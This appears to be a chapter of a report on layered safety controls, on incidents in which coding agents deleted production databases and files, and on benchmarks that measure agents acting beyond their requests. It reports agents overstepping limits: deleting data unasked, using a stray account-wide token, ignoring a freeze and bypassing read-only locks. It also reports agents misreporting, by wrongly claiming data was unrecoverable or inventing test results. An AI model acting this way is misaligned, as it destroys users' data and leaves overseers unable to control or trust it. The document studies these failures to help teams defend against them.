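Engineers have repeatedly found that their backups could fail together for reasons nobody had considered. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides such failures into those where one failure causes another and those where an outside cause produces both. Downer describes an example of each. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that controlled the aircraft. In June 1982, a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after it had glided out of the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

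Sometimes the shared weakness is the design itself. When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew, in June 1996, its guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was identical and shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

A software team can usually list what its layers share by asking what each one needs in order to work.

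| What two layers share | How one event defeats both | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | The token that can delete the data can also switch off the alarm | Put the alarm under an account that the agent cannot reach |
| A machine | A full disk stops the database and the program that should report the problem | Run the monitoring somewhere else |
| An administrator | One person misunderstands a setting and configures both layers wrongly | Have someone else set up or test one of the layers |
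| An assumption | The permission rule and the reviewer both trust that a database named "test" holds only test data | Make one layer check for live customer traffic instead of the name |
| A model | A second copy of the model reads the command and accepts the same faulty reasoning | Use a fixed rule, or a reviewer with different information |

A backup stored beside the data it protects may share the first two items on the list with that data. The fourth is the hardest to notice because everyone who could notice it probably makes the same assumption.

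A second copy of a model may catch a mistyped path or a forgotten condition, because models vary from one run to the next. It is much less likely to catch a mistake in Norman's sense if the wrong idea came from the model's training or from a misleading file that both copies read. Similarly, a person and an automated reviewer can miss the same error when both rely on the agent's own summary of what it did.

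### Can extra layers make things worse?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that backups can themselves cause failures, because every added part interacts with the others in ways that designers fail to foresee. As Downer recounts, Perrow thought that the Space Shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers. Backups also need a mechanism that determines when to use them, and that mechanism often has no backup. Downer cites research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in America's missile-warning network had nearly started nuclear wars.

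This objection applies to some layers much more than others. Removing a permission from a token reduces the system's possible behaviours. An automatic supervisor that pauses jobs and restores data adds many new ones, and it needs a powerful token of its own.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied the argument to people. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire for three reasons: an extra guard might be working with the attackers, which is a common-cause failure; guards might make less effort because they rely on one another; and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

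In reply, Bunn pointed out that the result depends on numbers nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the larger force was no longer useless. With a 5% reduction, it soon became almost completely effective. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements. Shirking and risk-taking are plausible in software teams too, but their extent is just as uncertain.

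Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that when a system has several defences, breaking one has no immediate visible effect. People under pressure to save money or time can therefore let a defence decay without noticing any harm, and they cannot see which other defences their colleagues have let decay. Eventually an ordinary action triggers the accident. Rasmussen drew this from court reports on disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, which he thought came from a steady drift under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent failures.

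A layer's miss rate has to include the time when it is broken and nobody has noticed. Suppose an alarm breaks once a year on average and stays broken until somebody tests it. It will be out of action about 1% of the time if the team tests it every week, and about 37% of the time if the team tests it once a year. Downer reports that in 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control for this kind of hidden failure. The control had a spare slide that was rarely used, so the slide could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster. Frequent tests are a good answer to Rasmussen where a layer can be tested safely, but they take time, and a team under pressure may drop them first.

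Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later argued that layered models leave out accidents in which no component fails. Suppose one program deletes the accounts of customers who have placed no orders for two years, and a second program moves all orders to a new database. Both meet their specifications. After the move, the first program finds no orders for anyone and deletes every account. Its token has the necessary permission, all the tests pass, and a reviewer looking at either program alone would find nothing wrong. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Reason's model among those that treat an accident as a chain of events, and such models fit this case badly.

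Leveson's argument is stronger against layers that look for a faulty part or a suspicious command than against controls that limit or reverse the damage. A limit of 100 account deletions a day would have stopped this accident early, and keeping deleted accounts recoverable for a time would have made it reversible. Both controls work without identifying the cause, as does the minimum capacity that AWS added to its server-removal tool.

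### When another layer helps

To judge a new layer, a team needs to know how often it stops mistakes that the existing layers let through. In the calculation with a shared tenth, the second layer misses 1 in 100 mistakes when the team tests it alone, but about 11 in 100 of those that get past the first. Testing the layers separately cannot reveal the larger figure, so the team has to collect mistakes that got past the first layer, or plant some, and count how many the second one stops.

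A layer should also cause less harm than it prevents, which is hard to achieve if it acts on every command. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is a mistaken deletion, and the team adds a third layer to the two that share a tenth of their failures. The new layer prevents about 8 harmful deletions in every 100,000 mistaken ones, or 8 in every billion commands. Now suppose this layer is an automatic repair tool that sometimes overwrites good data, and each overwrite does as much damage as a deletion. If that happens more than once in 125 million commands, the tool does more harm than it prevents.

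Brooker (2019), an engineer at AWS, similarly argues that the complexity added by duplicating components must not reduce availability more than the duplication improves it. He adds that the system must be able to run in a degraded state, detect reliably which components are healthy, and return to full redundancy afterwards. The same requirements make sense for safety controls. If a permission rule stops working, somebody should find out before the next mistaken command, and the team should know whether the agents may keep running while it is broken.

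The benefit also depends on how people respond to the extra protection. If a layer stops nine in ten mistaken deletions, but the developer feels safe enough to let the agents run ten times as many risky commands, as many mistaken deletions get through as before.

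## What happened when coding agents reached production systems?

Coding agents have deleted live databases and thousands of working files, mostly by running valid commands with access their users had given them or left available. Several owners recovered their data, often from a copy the agent could not access.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor as the harness, with Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The company's database ran on Railway, a cloud provider. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion a day after it happened. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side soon afterwards. They agree on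 the main events of Friday 24 April 2026:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not agree.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the block of storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. Deleting the volume required a token. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
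4. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service.
5. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. It also appeared to erase the volume's backups, because Railway stored them inside the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental staff had no record of the people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

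More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April its chief executive told him that the company had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every database, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab does not say outright that the recovered data came from these backups, but they are the most likely source.

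Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token could cover a single environment such as staging. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed.

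A staging-only token would have stopped this deletion. But those three levels restrict where a token works, not what it can do, so Crane could not have used them to get a token that could change domains in production but not delete anything. Railway's fourth option has finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether the command destroyed the backups. Crane believed it had, while Abdelwahab wrote that it had made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Railway has since added a delay before backups are deleted as well, which suggests that the old command at least began to delete them.

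This table lists the layers that could have prevented the loss or reversed it.

| Layer | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Instructions against destructive commands | The agent sent the command anyway |
| Separation of staging from production | The task was in staging, but the token worked in both |
| Keeping powerful tokens away from the agent | The token was in a file the agent could read |
| A token limited to its purpose | The token covered the whole account |
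| Confirmation before deletion | The API asked for none |
| Time to undo the deletion | Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours, but its API allowed none |
| Recent backups | They were inside the deleted volume |
| An older backup | It worked, but lacked the last three months |
| The provider's offsite backups | Railway recovered the data after about three days |

The list is long, but a single token or API command was enough to defeat many of the layers. The token bypassed both the separation of environments and the restriction to domain work that Crane had assumed. The API command bypassed the dashboard's waiting period and deleted the backups along with the data. Crane wrote that Cursor's built-in rules and his project's own rules had failed simultaneously, but both are text that the same model reads, so they were never independent. The rule that the agent later quoted was also narrower than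 its purpose. It banned destructive commands in Git, the tool that tracks versions of code, so it did not cover a request to Railway's API.

It is less clear whether an approval prompt failed. Crane quotes Cursor's advice that a person should approve privileged operations, but he does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands.

Railway changed its API within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. This soft delete would have been enough here because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. If nobody had looked until Monday morning, the 48 hours would already have run out on Sunday.

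Crane had also asked for deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to specific operations, backups stored away from the data, and published recovery times. Railway promised to review how customers choose a token's access. Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and wrote that an agent using it could not "go rogue". That is too strong, since an agent can use an approved tool on the wrong target. The server also would not have helped PocketOS if the old token had still been on the disk, because the agent could have used it to call the API directly, as it did before.

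### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. According to Fortune, the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to stop all changes to production, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

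The agent's commands ran despite the freeze, so it was evidently only a label, like the arrows on the rocket sensors, and not a technical restriction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

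The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it. If he had not checked, the agent's wrong answer could have made a recoverable loss permanent. The agent was a shared weakness because it both caused the damage and supplied the information about how to repair it.

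In October 2025, Replit announced that users could recover a deleted database for up to seven days, at first by asking its support staff (Replit, 2025). This protects against the deletion of a whole database, but it may not help when an agent empties the tables without deleting the database. The user would then still need a backup or an earlier version.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. In mid-December, Amazon engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

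The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case it did not. One senior employee called this outage, and another involving a different Amazon agent, "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a reply published the next day, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only one service in one of 39 regions, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It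 called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Most of this is compatible with the newspaper's account. An overly broad role made the deletion possible, and according to the Financial Times's sources, an agent then chose to carry it out. In its statement, Amazon does not say what Kiro did, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, so it neither confirms nor directly contradicts the 13 hours. The two accounts disagree most about the other outage. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

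Amazon afterwards made peer review by a second person mandatory for access to production. Such a review is a sensible control against user error, although The Decoder thought the new rule was hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. The lack of a second person's check had also helped cause the losses at Knight Capital. The rule shows which layer of defence Amazon thought was missing, but it shows little about whether the engineer or the agent made the worse decision.

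### Commands that did not look like deletions

The dangerous command at PocketOS had "delete" in its name, but in several other cases someone reading the command might not have noticed the danger.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots* describes a case from early 2026. A developer named Grigorev had let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. The agent removed a live database with two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev then added protection against deletion, scheduled regular database restore tests, and stopped the agent from running Terraform. He now reads every plan and runs any destructive step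 himself.

In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure.

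Prisma can make the comparison using a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from out-of-date files. Two tables did not come back because the old files did not include them. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though backups and other copies restored part of the content. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates the incident to 28 July and records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

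The command's name suggests that it only compares things. A permission rule that blocks commands containing "drop" or "delete" would have let it through, and a tired reviewer might have too. A database account without permission to remove tables would have stopped it, whatever its name. Prisma's makers changed the tool instead. On 30 July, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. This is mistake-proofing, because the setting where someone could enter the live database's address no longer exists.

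Most, but not all, of these reports concern Anthropic's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described losing an entire database while Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, was trying to fix an administrator's login. According to the agent's explanation, it had deleted all the tables while resetting the password.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which a developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The files were for software that analysed historical prices of stock options. Ten repair tasks went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the test copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that hold no files themselves but point to another folder. The danger came from these junctions rather than from the command,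 because a program that opened one would see the original files.

The agent's clean-up treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the error to a script the agent had written. The clean-up deleted more than 500 files a second, so an alarm would have helped little unless it could stop the script automatically.

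The deletion also ruined the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that commenters criticised the developer for having no remote backup. A history stored on the same disk as the project protects against a bad edit, but much less against a script that deletes whole folders.

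The ten earlier successes were weak evidence that the eleventh task was safe, especially because rebuilding the test copy was a different kind of task from the repairs.

Testing a safeguard can cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test that put a developer's own files at risk. A team that plants dangerous commands to see whether a safeguard stops them should do so where a missed command can't do any damage.

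### The television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) added that the premiere would move from 22 November to 2027.

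TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit and no AI was involved. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported this finding but kept the agent in its headline. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) covered the denial more fully. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed but the raw footage had survived, so editors could cut the season again.

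A broadcaster has reasons to play down an embarrassing loss, but a named official reporting an investigation is better evidence than second-hand reports from unnamed sources. The case should not count as an agent incident unless stronger evidence appears. It still shows an unguarded failure mode, because the backup did not work, and that failure would have mattered just as much if an agent had deleted the files.

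### What was missing

The next table compares the main cases. The third column lists controls that the owners or companies suggested, or that follow from how the failure happened.

| Incident | How the damage happened | Missing or failed controls | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent changed production during a freeze | An enforced freeze; a separate production database | Lemkin recovered the data himself |
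| Kiro, December 2025 | The agent deleted an environment to recreate it, according to the Financial Times | A narrower role; approval by a second person | Service returned, after 13 hours by the same account |
| Terraform, early 2026 | The agent removed a database and its snapshots | Protection against deletion; a backup stored separately | Amazon's support staff helped to restore the data within about a day |
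| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent used a token from an unrelated file | A narrow token; confirmation; soft delete in the API; a separate recent backup | Railway recovered the data in about three days |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The agent gave Prisma the live address as a disposable database | A restricted database account; a test database | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content |
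| Windows junctions, September 2026 | A clean-up script followed pointers to the original files | Read-only access to the originals; a remote backup | The Git history could not restore the files |
| Swedish television, October 2026 (TV4 found no AI involvement) | A person deleted the edit, according to TV4 | A working backup | Editors are cutting the season again from raw footage |

In all six cases that involved an agent, it could change or delete something that its task did not require it to. In three of them, the copies the owner was relying on disappeared with the data: the backups inside PocketOS's volume, Grigorev's snapshots and the Git history on the developer's disk. An agent can destroy a backup without targeting it if one command reaches both the data and the backup.

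The table is less reliable as a list of what to fix first, because naming a control that would have stopped an accident is much easier than knowing whether people would have kept it working. A second engineer, for example, might have approved Kiro's plan. The 48-hour soft delete would more likely have worked for PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss at once and Railway's dashboard already offered the same protection.

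### The limits of incident reports

Like the reports on Knight and S3, these cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm. Ten serious deletions would be a rate of one in 100,000 if agents had carried out a million tasks, but one in 100 million if they had carried out a billion. Surveys and controlled tests are better suited to estimating the rate.

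The number of reported accidents is also unreliable. A hobbyist who loses a website may post about it the same evening, while a company may say nothing. The public learned of the Kiro interruption because Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. Editors also find an agent that deletes a database more interesting than a person who does the same, so the reports cannot show that agents are more careless than people. The television story spread around the world as an AI accident, but the same loss would probably have attracted much less attention if an employee had caused it.

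Several articles can also come from one witness. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) brought the Windows case to a wide audience, and articles in at least two other languages followed. They are all based on a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so anyone counting the articles would overestimate the evidence.

Early reports may also be wrong about the damage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports significant data loss but does not mention that Railway recovered the data. It also describes a 30-hour outage, apparently because Crane's post covered the first 30 hours. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records.

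The people and companies describing these incidents usually have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway and Amazon were defending their products, and Prisma's makers were announcing a new version. Their accounts may still be true, but statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Railway's admission that its API had no way to undo a deletion.

Successful controls are rarely reported here, as was also true in the aviation and medical reports. When a database refuses an agent's delete command, it returns an error message, and the event doesn't make the news. Approval prompts and access tokens with narrow permissions may have stopped the same mistake thousands of times.

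The reports are weakest on why the model acted as it did. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Replit's agent described itself as "panicking" when it received empty results. Headlines called these replies confessions.

A model asked to explain a deletion generates new text from the conversation so far, which by then includes the deletion and the user's angry messages, whereas a person who confesses may remember what they were thinking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that studies have found agents inclined to please the user. An apology that lists every broken rule is a likely continuation, whether or not it describes the process that led to the command.

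Some parts of a confession can still be useful because somebody can check them. The harness's record would show whether the PocketOS agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the command, but not whether it "guessed" or whether Replit's agent "panicked". Replit's agent also got a much simpler fact wrong when it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

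## How often do coding agents act beyond what was asked, and why?

Coding agents often go beyond what the user asked when an instruction is vague, but nobody has reliably measured how often this happens in ordinary use. In a test built around vague instructions, agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of runs. In a collection of 20,574 real sessions, researchers found 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse. Agents usually seem to overstep because they pursue the user's task too far or guess wrongly about what they are changing.

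### Sixty-nine tasks and 2,208 instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. It has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting old branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

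For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and then varied the wording in three ways:

- Intent has four levels, from a clearly stated action to a vague request.
- Target also has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning everything that one mistaken action could damage, has two levels. The wording places the action either somewhere contained or on a shared or production system.

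This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 in all. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across the 32 versions, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

Each agent worked in an isolated container with real tools such as Git, plus imitations of services too large to include. It could run commands without confirmation. A program compared the system before and after the run, using a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. An agent that reported success after changing the wrong thing got no credit.

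One family of tasks involves deleting stale branches (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). In a simplified example with invented names, a repository has three branches that someone might call old. The user has finished with `login-old`, has unfinished work on `payments-old`, and shares `release-old` with the rest of the team. The user wants to delete only `login-old` but types "delete the old branch".

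| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks which branch the user means | No action |
| Deletes `login-old` with the ordinary command | Safe success, even if it was a lucky guess |
| Deletes `payments-old` instead | Wrong target |
| Deletes `login-old` with a force option that skips Git's check for unmerged work | Over-scope |
| Deletes every branch ending in "old" | Wrong target and over-scope |

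Ji and colleagues count a run as an overstep if it has a wrong-target error or an over-scope error. In a wrong-target error, the agent changes an object the user did not mean it to change. In an over-scope error, it does more than the task required, which can happen even when it acts on the right object.

### Vague targets did the most harm

The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model.

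| Harness and model | Agent acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep, as a share of runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

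According to the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs" crossed a boundary. The full results show that this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted (the fourth column divided by the second). Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The ranking of models also depends on which runs are counted. DeepSeek-v4 looks as safe as any other model when it acts, but it had the most oversteps overall because it nearly always acted.

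Unclear targets reduced safety the most. When the instruction named the exact object, 68% of the agents' actions were safe. With the vaguest targets, only 9% were, and the share of actions that hit a wrong target rose from 10% to 75%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of safe actions from 51% to 29%. Even when the instruction named the exact object, 31% of actions exceeded the scope of the request.

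Signs that an action could cause wide damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. This was a weaker test than the other two because blast radius, the extent of possible damage, had only two levels. However, over-scope errors were most common on the tasks closest to live systems. They occurred in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14% to 38% on other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues explain that a change to shared routing or alert settings can easily affect more than the object the user named.

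Agents could have asked the user for clarification, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38% to 45% of runs, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-v4. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model a specific tool for asking. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but a larger blast radius hardly changed how often they asked. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the model an obvious question to ask, while a dangerous command with a clear target leaves no missing fact to ask about.

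These rates do not describe ordinary work. Only a quarter of the benchmark's prompts name the exact target, which does not match how users write instructions, and many users keep confirmations on. The scoring also accepts only one action per task, so it may penalise a sensible alternative. Ji and colleagues call their figures a "lower-bound stress test" because the containers are simpler than real systems. The lower-bound claim seems doubtful, since real systems also offer context and human checks that could reduce the rate. The comparisons between clear and vague wording are more useful than the averages.

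### Do clear instructions and newer models prevent it?

Clear instructions help, but agents sometimes overstep anyway. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine file tasks, such as deleting a named file or moving a function to another file. The agents, which ran on two open-source harnesses with models mostly from 2025, deleted files they hadn't been asked to delete in 8% to 24% of runs. In one of the four kinds of task, the agent had to work out which file did not belong, so some of these deletions may have been wrong guesses. When asked to write code, agents made unrequested deletions in at most 0.5% of runs.

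In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when the prompt states what they may do. In one of the 500 scenarios, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents in their example deleted the passwords. For 76 scenarios, the researchers wrote one prompt that stated what the agent could do and another that didn't. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0–4% to 16–21%, depending on the model. The researchers hand-picked these scenarios, however, and for the one model they checked on the full benchmark, the effect was under 3 percentage points, compared with 17 on the hand-picked set.

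The harness made a larger difference. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before continuing. This caution did not seem to hinder the work much, as OpenHands completed slightly more tasks on average. The exact rates are uncertain, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged were acceptable.

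Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make the test resemble real work. They took the opening of 100 real coding sessions and had one model continue each session, writing both the user's messages and the results of commands, while a second model played the agent. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations:

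- When a colleague's login details lay in a nearby file and the agent's own had stopped working, the agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100.
- When the user only asked questions, the agents edited files in 6 to 31 sessions, though some edits affected only comments or notes.
- When a file they needed to edit was read-only, they tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 sessions.

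An agent might reasonably mistake a read-only error for a fault, so the researchers repeated the third test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer overrode the read-only setting in any session, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. By the rule of three, no violations in 100 sessions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, so a written rule is still a weak control for something as serious as a deleted database.

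The agents did nothing alarming in most of these sessions, and about seven in ten received the lowest possible score for overeagerness. The situation affected the score more than the choice of model did. Some agents never found the colleague's login details, so they had no chance to misuse them.

Strong models from 2026 can also cause harm while completing a task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked separately whether an agent finished its task and whether it did a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent had to add the contents of one file to another with a script that could run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent avoided the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the damage being checked for.

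Chen and colleagues adjusted the wording of ordinary tasks until weaker models completed them harmfully, then chose 150 of the 1,046 resulting cases, so the 37% is not a typical success rate. They found that stronger models often repeat the same harm, and that checking only whether the task succeeded will miss it.

### What happens in ordinary sessions?

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, for moments when a developer corrected or objected to the agent. They found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these and done work beyond the request in 10%, for example by editing code when the developer had only asked a question, and an episode could count as both.

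Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%, or about one per 1,900 sessions) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting uncommitted work or publishing a release without confirmation.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. The developers had chosen to make their sessions public, and Tang and colleagues could not count harm that nobody mentioned in the chat. The model that rated the damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, and a few wrong labels could change a count of 11 considerably. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% were resolved only after the developer pushed back, and an agent working overnight would have nobody to do that.

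Even a rate this low can produce many cases when there are many users. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, studied a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. If one session in 1,900 caused damage that was hard to reverse, that sample alone would contain nearly 7,000 cases. But nobody has shown that the rate applies to Copilot's users.

### What 290 reports of file damage show

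Public reports are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm, but they can show how it happens. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, where users report faults in software, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

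Of these reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 by hand and used an agent to label the full set, then reviewed its labels.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits in the paper, 44% overwrote or corrupted files, 39% deleted them, and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial work to repair. The paper proposes a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes for review.

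Agents were poor at noticing the harm. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% they acknowledged the damage and apologised, and in 11% they gave a false account of it, for instance by inventing test results. A team therefore cannot rely on the agent to report the damage. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, but that figure is probably too high because people who never notice a loss do not report it.

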